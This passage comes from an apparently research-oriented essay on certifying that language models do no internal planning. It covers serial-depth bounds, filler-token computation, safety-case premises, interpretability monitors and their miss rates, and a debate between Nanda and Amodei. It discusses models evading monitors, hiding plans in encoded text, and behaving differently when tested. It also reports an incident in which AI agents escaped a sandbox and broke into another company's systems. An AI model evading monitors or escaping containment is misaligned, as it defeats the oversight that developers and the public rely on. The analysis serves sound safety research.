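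The hardness results therefore don't rule out certifying a trained network, but they imply that any fast method must assume something about the network's structure, such as that its mechanisms are compact or that it stores quantities linearly. Researchers can test that assumption on the parts of a network they understand, but to claim that the network does no planning, they also need the assumption to hold in the rest of it.

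## Ruling planning out by limiting the computation

Another way to rule out planning is to show that a network lacks the capacity for it. This requires no search for a plan and no assumption about how the network would store one. The argument is based on the network's architecture, which its designers know exactly, and it holds for every input and any weights training might produce.

The relevant limit is usually on serial depth, the maximum number of steps a network can run in sequence before it writes a token, with each step using the result of the one before. A transformer does a lot of arithmetic for each token, but mostly in parallel. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones during a forward pass, so a transformer with 60 layers can't run a chain of more than 60 layer-sized steps.

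### Long chains and many alternatives

Suppose a planner has three options at each step and looks four steps ahead. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 endpoints, so a program that examined them one at a time would need 81 sequential evaluations. A wide network could instead compute all three positions after the first step at once, then all nine after the second, then 27, then 81, which takes four rounds. It could score all 81 endpoints in a fifth round and find the best in seven more by comparing them in pairs, for a total of 12 sequential rounds.

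With ten options per step there are 10,000 endpoints, but the chain grows to only 19 rounds. The network would have to hold 10,000 positions at once, so it would run out of width long before it ran out of depth. Limited depth therefore restricts the length of a dependent chain much more than the number of alternatives the network can consider.

Some long chains can also be shortened. To check whether a route connects two points on a map, a network could first record which points each point can reach in one step. Combining these records shows which points are reachable in two steps, then four, then eight, and after ten rounds the records cover routes of 1,024 steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve this problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* has similar results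 for several graph problems. A depth limit therefore limits planning only if the planning problem has no such shortcut.

### What the theorems assume

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the best-known limit of this kind. They make these assumptions:

- The number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer.
- For an input of *n* tokens, each number inside the network has on the order of log *n* bits.
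- The blocks that process each position need little memory.
- The network makes a single decision, such as choosing the next token, and doesn't read its own earlier output.

Such a transformer can solve only problems in uniform TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits can solve with gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the input, but the longest path through them has a fixed length. "Uniform" means that one simple procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends this limit to transformers with much higher numerical precision than any practical network uses.

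Merrill and Sabharwal list AI planning among the problems that these transformers can't solve exactly. Several of these exclusions depend on unproven conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. All of them are also asymptotic, meaning they apply only to large enough inputs, and the theorem doesn't specify how large. A deployed model has a maximum input length, so the theorem might not exclude any plan the model could need. The theorem also rules out only exact solutions to every case of a problem, and a planner can be dangerous even if it solves only some cases.

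### Counting the steps in a real model

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) replaces the asymptotic limit with a number for each model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a written token. This length is the number of simple operations on the path, each on at most two numbers. Adding 1,024 numbers, for example, takes ten steps, because pairs can be added at the same time.

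The true depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, but any such circuit gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the model with one billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text raises the largest model's bound by only 20 steps.

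These numbers look large because they count single additions and multiplications. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, a residual stream of *d* numbers and *S* tokens of text:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log<sub>2</sub> *d* + log<sub>2</sub> *S* + 17)

With *d* = 4,096 and *S* = 131,072, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, so 60 layers give a depth of 4,920. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with ordinary written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

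Neither paper converts depth into a number of planned steps. If every planned step took a full layer, the 60-layer network could look at most 60 steps ahead. But a network might fit several steps into one layer or use a shortcut like the one for routes on a map, so 60 is not a proven limit.

### What models solve without writing anything down

Experiments suggest that language models use far less depth than they have. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested planning on star-shaped graphs, which have several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. The model is given the graph's connections and the endpoint of one branch, and has to name the first node on the way there without writing anything else. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole branch internally. The table shows the longest branches on which models did reliably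 better than guessing.

| Model and training | Steps |
|---|---|
| Transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million weights, trained only on this task | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, on longer branches than they trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the most tested |

Larger models improved more in the number of branches they could handle than in the number of steps. The small transformer failed with ten branches even at three steps. Qwen 2.5-7B solved that case perfectly but failed at four steps, regardless of the number of branches.

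These figures reflect the difficulty of discovering the method when training rewarded only the final answer, rather than a limit on the models' capacity. Models trained on six-step problems never did better than chance, yet models trained on five-step problems could solve some with six, seven or eight. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite work by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers searched graphs at least 15 steps deep after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Ordinary training contains plenty of easy problems, so a developer can't assume that the same difficulty will keep a deployed model from learning the method.

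Results also vary greatly between tasks. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with written reasoning turned off, and counted each fact a model had to combine as a hop. The table gives the range for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models.

| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a node exactly this far away in a random graph | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
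| Follow a chain of facts stated in the prompt | – | 100% | at least 94% |

At six hops, Kimi still followed 29% of the chains stated in the prompt. When the models had to recall the facts from training, they got only 37–64% right at two hops and at most 12% at four or more, although they knew every fact separately. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports an even lower limit for newly trained models with up to eight billion weights. None reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about birth years, even after training on a trillion tokens.

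Each of these measurements is a null result beyond some number of steps, and another task or prompt could raise that number.

### What weakens a depth bound

An architectural bound holds for any task, but it depends on where the hidden computation has to stop. The table, based on work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues, shows how several designs change the bound.

| Design | Effect on hidden depth |
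|---|---|
| Written reasoning in ordinary text | No increase, because the chain passes through readable tokens |
| Running all the layers *k* times before each token | Multiplied by *k* |
| Feeding hidden states back in for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens | Multiplied by 1,000 |
| Storing activations in a memory that later calls read and update | No limit from the layout alone |

Written reasoning removes any fixed limit on the total length of a plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a transformer must pass through the written text at some point, but adds that this doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text. The depth measure used by Sheffield and colleagues counts text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, even if later training has garbled it. Developers can therefore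 calculate the depth before training begins, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that the text is legible.

Running layers repeatedly became a public issue after press reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, uses this design. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that repeated layers add hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the reports by saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of the models just before Astra. It also matters whether Pachocki's figure covers one token or a whole answer, because in one proposed design, early passes on a new token can read what later passes stored for previous tokens. The chain of hidden computation then grows with every token written, even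 if the number of passes per token is small.

In an ordinary transformer, partial results can also pass from one token position to later ones without appearing in the text. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When they replaced the activations at the dots with those from another question, that question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among DeepSeek's candidates.

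Filler doesn't lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps, because information from a filler dot still has to move up through the same layers. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate results formed in the same order of layers with and without filler, but were spread over more positions with it. The extra positions seem to let the model do more computation in parallel. A bound on depth therefore still holds, but a test of what a model can do without written reasoning should include filler, or it will underestimate the model.

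### Comparing a bound with an inspection

A capacity bound covers untested inputs, including adversarial ones. It also covers deliberately hidden planners, because even an undetectable mechanism would have to fit into the available layers. Interpretability can't easily provide either assurance.

A limit on depth is only a loose bound on planning. The chess network Leela looks ahead within 15 layers, so a limit strict enough to exclude its look-ahead would exclude almost every useful transformer. A depth limit also can't exclude a long plan that training has already stored as responses, because the network no longer has to work it out. And because the limit applies to all computation equally, it can't distinguish planning a rhyme from planning to evade a monitor, whereas inspecting the network might.

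Interpretability and limits on computation can support each other. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes, also carries hidden numbers from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model's depth bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can read what is carried between passes, but only 1.1 times if someone can. Researchers then only have to interpret what is carried between passes, not the whole network.

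Reading only part of what is passed on isn't enough, because the rest could contain a plan. A developer could pass on only the decoded text and discard everything else, but the text might then become a code. Sheffield and colleagues describe a model that converts its activations into long passages of text and back with almost no loss. They count this as hidden computation because training has led the words to encode activations instead of their ordinary meaning.

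For a standard language model, a combined argument could run as follows:

1. Use the architecture to bound how much computation can happen between written tokens.
2. Monitor the written reasoning for plans too long to fit within that bound.
3. Examine the activations for the shorter plans that do fit.

Outsiders can check the first step only if companies disclose enough about their designs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies regularly publish externally verified information about them. For the second step, OpenAI reports that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Brauer and colleagues have a partial method for the third step. They used the logit lens to read likely words at each filler position, subtracted what was common to all examples, and gave the 50 strongest candidates to a language model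 to interpret. With the best interpreter, this recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values without any training on the right answers. However, these tasks had one or two definite values to find, which a plan may not have.

Short plans may also be enough to produce long-term behaviour. A chess player who looks seven moves ahead on every turn can win a 60-move game without planning the whole game. A language model could pursue a goal over thousands of tokens in the same way, by making a new short plan at each token and using the text it has already written to track its progress. Each plan would fit within the depth bound, and the text might record only ordinary actions. For a model that acts over many steps, inspection would therefore need a low miss rate for short plans, however tight the bound on long ones.

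## What a safety argument from absence would have to show

A low miss rate is only one of the things a developer would have to establish before citing an absence of planning as a reason to deploy a system. The full argument has five premises:

1. The definition of planning covers every kind that could lead to the harm in question.
2. The tests would have found such planning, with a known miss rate.
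3. The inputs tested represent the inputs in deployment.
4. Nothing that comes later, such as fine-tuning, tools, memory or surrounding software, adds planning.
5. Without internal planning, the harm is unlikely enough to accept.

If all five premises are true, the system is safe enough to deploy in that setting, as far as that harm is concerned. But if each has an independent 95% chance of being true, there is only a 77% chance that all five are. For 99% confidence in the whole argument, each premise could have only about a 0.2% chance of being false.

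### Where absence fits among proposed safety cases

A structured argument of this kind is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context is part of the claim, so a safety case for a robot in a locked warehouse does not show that the same robot is safe on a public street.

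*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisors vouch for it. An argument from the absence of planning belongs to the first type. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) divides that type into arguments that a model can't scheme and arguments that it can't cause the harm. A model that can't plan presumably can't scheme, so proof that planning is absent would support the argument that the model can't scheme.

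Anthropic thinks that inability is probably the cleanest argument for current models but expects to need others as models improve. It has sketched three safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could sabotage their work. One of them relies on interpretability, and the developers would proceed as follows:

1. They train feature dictionaries on every layer and pick out features related to deception, secret agendas and malign plans.
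2. While the model is in use, they monitor these features. If a feature of high concern becomes active, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, the session ends.
3. If this happens more than a handful of times, they withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

To validate the detectors, the developers would run them on three models deliberately trained to misbehave. At least some of the features would have to activate every time these models misbehaved, but not in harmless situations, and switching the features off would have to prevent the misbehaviour. A red team would also build more misaligned models and try to get them past a blue team that runs the whole procedure.

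In this sketch, the developers assume that the model is capable of complex planning and claim only that harmful reasoning would set off an alarm. That is easier to defend than the claim that the model never plans, but they would still infer from the absence of an alarm that a session contained no harmful plan. Most of the five premises therefore apply to this sketch too. Anthropic says that none of its three sketches fully succeeds.

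### What would support or defeat each premise

The definition of planning should start from the harm. A team worried that a model will hide its actions from a monitor could list the ways the model might do this and work out what it would have to represent in advance for each. The definition gains support if outsiders look for a way it doesn't cover and fail to find one. A single counterexample defeats it. If the team tested only for search, for example, a counterexample would be a system that uses a predicted future to guide its actions without comparing alternatives.

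The definition can also fail by describing the wrong motive. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), a post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, points out that a system might confine people for what it represents as their own good. A detector for malicious intent would miss such a plan.

Estimating the miss rate requires blind trials on many planning networks, built in different ways. The three models in Anthropic's sketch are far too few. Even if the detectors caught all three, the miss rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The contest between red and blue teams would supply more cases, but Anthropic doesn't know what should count as a victory. If the blue team loses once, improves its methods and then wins ten rounds, only those ten rounds test the improved methods. The miss rate could still be as high as 26%, or higher if the red team's models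 resemble each other.

Avoiding false alarms tends to raise the miss rate. Anthropic expects a feature for harmful plans to activate when a model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. If the developers raise the activation threshold so that fiction no longer ends the session, they will probably miss some real plans.

Anthropic also proposes a way to avoid missing rare features. Developers would measure how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden behaviour, and how many examples a dictionary needs to learn a feature. If planting takes 5,000 examples and the dictionary needs 500, training the dictionary on a tenth of the model's data should be enough, but if planting takes only 250, even all the data would be too little. The method assumes that accidental misbehaviour needs at least as many examples as deliberate planting, and Anthropic concedes that the numbers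 might be impractical.

A measured miss rate is no longer valid if training has rewarded the model for not triggering the detectors. The sketch therefore requires that the features never be used in training.

A random sample of real requests is the best choice of test inputs, because the results carry over to later requests of the same kind. That stops being true if users start asking for different things or someone writes inputs designed to trigger a plan. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company's evaluations before deployment had not captured them, so it paused access and built new evaluations. These were failures of behaviour, not hidden plans that a test had missed, but tests that don't represent how a company's own employees use a model are unlikely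 to represent how the public will use it.

A capable model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's sketch would steer features related to truth so that the model treats a test as real use, then check whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic acknowledges that steering could produce activations so unusual that the model detects them. Another of its sketches trains a linear probe to distinguish tests from real use, assuming that if the probe can't, the model can't either. But a failed probe is another null result, and the model might use a nonlinear difference that a linear probe can't detect.

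The fourth premise is that nothing later adds planning. The easiest way to support it is to test the complete system as it will run, with its tools, memory and software, and to repeat the tests after every change, because any untested change removes that support. Testing Leela's network alone, for example, would miss the tree search that the surrounding software adds.

Further training can change what the features mean, so that developers have to rebuild their detectors. Anthropic's sketch includes an option to run the whole procedure for finding features on each of the three deliberately misaligned models, which avoids assuming that the features stay the same. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one reader worried that a model that keeps learning in use would quickly make all interpretations outdated. Someone replied that they expected the tools to break only if the extra training used a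 sizeable share of the original computing power, and suggested refreshing them regularly. But training can also add a plan while the detectors still work, so an earlier null result may no longer hold.

Anthropic warns that, even if a model's weights never change, its representations could shift over a long context until the detectors no longer identify its reasoning.

The last premise is about the harm, and interpretability can't supply the evidence for it. A team could support it by showing that the harm requires a long series of steps that differ each time, and that the system fails at such tasks when the situation is altered. The premise fails if stored responses can do the same damage, or if a user supplies the plan, because a model that never plans can still help a criminal one step at a time. The team also has to state what probability counts as "unlikely enough", which Anthropic's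 sketches deliberately leave open.

### What developers relied on in 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alignment training, containment and monitoring as the guidelines' three pillars. The guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning runs, not deployment.

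These measures can be used even if a model plans. Containment, for example, is meant to hold regardless of what the model is trying to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on security and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the first layer of monitoring in this system uses an interpretability method, probes on activations, to spot suspicious patterns. Other models then review the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI tested the new system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It raised an alert about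 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards because of that incident, so the test is weak evidence of how often they would miss a new one.

Anthropic had earlier tried to write a real safety case, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. It called such cases "uncharted territory for the field". Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, recounts that the work took six months and information from hundreds of people, and that the 60-page report identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe. He found the usual division into capability, alignment and control arguments inadequate for today's models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. This makes a general claim of inability hard to defend.

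A safety argument about one particular model could still rely on an absence of planning. But that would be an odd claim to make about the models these companies now sell for long independent tasks, which have to plan in some form to do the work.

### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bets strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will provide an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He says Anthropic aims to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

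Amodei wants such a tool mainly because behaviour is poor evidence about deception. Talking to a model to find out whether it deceives people is, he writes, a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He is optimistic because recent progress has been fast. Researchers went from a few readable neurons to millions of features, and then to circuits that show steps in a model's reasoning. In one experiment, several teams found a deliberately planted flaw, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. He also acknowledges that much is missing. He counts more than 30 million features found in a medium-sized model but thinks that even a small one may contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at about 3%.

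Nanda used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now rejects that view, though he still thinks the field deserves investment. He agrees that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour, but accuses people who make this argument of holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He points to superposition, errors in the tools, and the lack of a ground truth to check their results against. He also asks how anyone could prove a negative, since even if researchers understood 99% of a model, a deceptive circuit could be in the rest. In the comments, he adds that he would be shocked if probes could detect things with more than 99% confidence in new generations of models and unfamiliar situations.

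Nanda and Amodei disagree less than they seem to, because they have different levels of reliability in mind. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, while Amodei wants a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. A tool that missed 10% of planning networks and gave no false alarms might well satisfy Amodei. A null result from it would lower a 50% probability of planning to 9%, which would be a great advance on current tools but still fall far short of Nanda's standard. Nanda added a note to his post saying that Amodei's essay doesn't quite make the claim he had set out to refute.

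Nanda has the better case on certification for now. Amodei's evidence is that the tools have found things, which shows what they can detect but not how much they miss. Nanda's forecast is less secure, and he admits he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve.

One reader proposed a way around the problem of the last 1%. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from only that part, and nobody would have to prove that the rest was harmless. This is a good idea in principle, and it would replace an incomplete explanation of the model with a complete explanation of a slightly different system. But another reader estimated that the best existing explanations account for 20–50% of the small parts they address. A further reply warned that the exact strengths of a dictionary's features could carry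 information that researchers don't know about, so the rebuilt system might be less well understood than it looked.

Another reader thought that safety didn't require a complete list of a model's features, and that it was enough to know whether deception was high and rising or low and falling from one generation of models to the next. Even a test that misses most cases could reveal a trend if its miss rate stayed constant. But a new generation that encoded its plans differently would look the same on the test as one that planned less.

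Nanda's team has since moved away from fully reverse-engineering models towards work that researchers can validate on today's models with objective tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect anything else to either.

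### What testing alone can show

Engineers of safety-critical software faced a similar problem. For some life-critical systems, the acceptable probability of failure was between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that such requirements are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating such reliability than achieving it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted the 1993 paper.

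Under the rule of three, engineers would have to run a system for three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 342 years.

A past without failures also says surprisingly little about the future. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, the probability that a system which has run for *t* hours without failing will run for another *s* hours is

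*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After one failure-free year, the chance of another is 1 in 2, and the chance of ten more failure-free years is 1 in 11.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose a service answers 100 million requests a day and its developer wants to show that the model acts on a harmful plan less than once a year, or less than once in 36.5 billion requests. The developer would need about 110 billion test requests without a harmful plan, or three years of traffic, and a test that never missed one.

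Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. The international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

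Knowing something about a system's structure should help, but engineers can't assume that its parts fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail once in about 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But different programmers may make the same mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how rarely the programs fail together would again take billions of hours. Similarly, interpretability tests that share blind spots don't provide independent evidence that a network does no planning.

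Engineers have partly solved this problem by pairing two programs. The first does the whole job and fails on, say, one request in 10,000. The second handles only the critical part and is simple enough for engineers to be 99% sure that it has no faults. Whether the second program has a fault doesn't depend on which request arrives, so the chance that both fail on a given request is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. This works only if both estimates are sound, and a single misunderstanding of the requirements could make both wrong.

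In an AI system, the first program could be a language model that handles payments, and the second a short program that blocks any payment above a limit. It is much easier to prove that the short program has no faults than to prove that the model does no internal planning.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

How much evidence of absence a team needs depends on what else protects people from the system. The probability of the harm is

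*P*(harm) = *P*(plans) × *P*(harm | plans) + *P*(doesn't plan) × *P*(harm | doesn't plan)

A null result lowers *P*(plans), while control measures lower *P*(harm | plans). Suppose a team can accept a one in 10,000 chance of harm from planning, starts from a 50% chance that the system plans, and has a test without false alarms. If it has no other safeguards, it has to assume that a system that plans will cause harm. The test then needs a miss rate of about one in 10,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the team would have to detect the planning in about 30,000 independent networks without a miss. If other safeguards would stop all but one in 1,000 planning systems from causing harm, the team can accept a 10% chance that the system plans. Detecting the planning in 26 out of 26 networks would then be enough.

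A null result is therefore far more useful as one safeguard among several than as the only one. The table lists three proposed grades of evidence.

| Grade | Evidence required | What the team may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the estimate | A null result on stated inputs, and some measurement of how often the test succeeds on known planners | Planning is less likely than before, but every other safeguard stays |
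| Supports a bounded claim | A blind miss rate on planners built in several ways, inputs sampled from the deployment, and tests of the complete system | This system probably doesn't do this kind of planning in this setting, so the team may count the result as one layer among several |
| Can carry the argument alone | A proof or complete explanation that covers every possible input, a system that can't change, and separate evidence that the harm requires planning | The system can't do the harm by planning, and no other safeguard has to prevent it |

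A safety argument from absence can be graded no higher than its weakest premise. If a team's method rarely misses planning but the team tested only a few hand-picked prompts, a null result only lowers the estimated probability that the network plans. A null result with no measured miss rate doesn't reach even the lowest grade, because it might have been just as likely if the network did plan.

Some developers may object that no system they would want to sell could reach the top grade. That is probably true of a general assistant, but it is a reason to use other safeguards rather than relax the grade. A bounded claim is sufficient only alongside those safeguards, and calling it a certificate would encourage people to remove them.

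### A warehouse cart and a language model

A hypothetical network steers a cart through a warehouse with 100 junctions. It receives the cart's current junction, the destination, and which of 12 aisles are blocked, and outputs the next direction. Fixed software marks this information on a grid, and the network has two layers, each of which passes information only between directly neighbouring junctions.

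The two junction numbers take seven bits each and the aisles take 12, so the input has 26 bits. That allows about 67 million inputs, including those with numbers that match no junction and could come only from a faulty sensor. At 100,000 inputs per second, a computer could run all of them in about 11 minutes, so the test would not have to rely on a representative sample.

The layout also limits what the network can work out. After two layers, the output at the cart's junction can't depend on a blockage more than two junctions away. The network therefore can't plan a longer detour around today's blocked aisles, although it may have stored detours that worked in training. If the team defines planning as working out such a detour, this limit proves that the network doesn't plan, and the proof has no miss rate. The network might still look one or two junctions ahead, so the team can't claim that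 it does no planning at all.

To keep the top grade, the team has to freeze the weights and examine the software that assigns destinations. If that software chooses a whole series of destinations by comparing outcomes, the system plans even though the network doesn't. The team also needs to know whether harm requires planning. Here it doesn't, because a stored response could send the cart into an aisle reserved for people.

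But the team can check for that directly by searching all 67 million answers for a move into a reserved aisle. If it finds none, the network never steers the cart there, whether or not it plans, so the team doesn't need the proof of absence. When a system is small enough for this kind of certificate, it may often be possible to check its behaviour directly as well.

A developer might want to claim that a frontier language model doesn't plan internally to evade its monitors. The developer can't claim that the model does no planning at all, because smaller models already plan articles and rhymes. The definition therefore has to distinguish evasion from harmless planning, and Anthropic cautions that whether a feature is harmful may depend on the circuit it belongs to. The miss rates measured so far are for other hidden behaviours, and they are high. The public chooses the model's inputs, and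 the product adds tools and memory that change often. Even a model that makes no plans itself could follow one it reads on a web page.

This evidence reaches only the first grade. If the developer starts with a 5% probability that the model plans to evade its monitors, and the test misses 40% of such models but never raises a false alarm, a null result lowers the probability to about 2%. That reduction is useful alongside a sandbox and a monitor, but it wouldn't justify removing either.

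To reach the second grade, the developer could narrow the claim to a coding assistant with fixed weights, no memory between sessions and no internet access, and to one kind of plan, such as slipping a flaw past a code reviewer. Other researchers would train about 60 models to do this, by as many different methods as possible, and mix them with models that write equally flawed code by accident. A team that had not been told which models were which would then try to identify the planners from the models' activations on samples of real coding tasks. If the team found every planner, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 5%. This assumes that the 60 models are independent and that a model that learned to do this in ordinary training would be no harder to catch.
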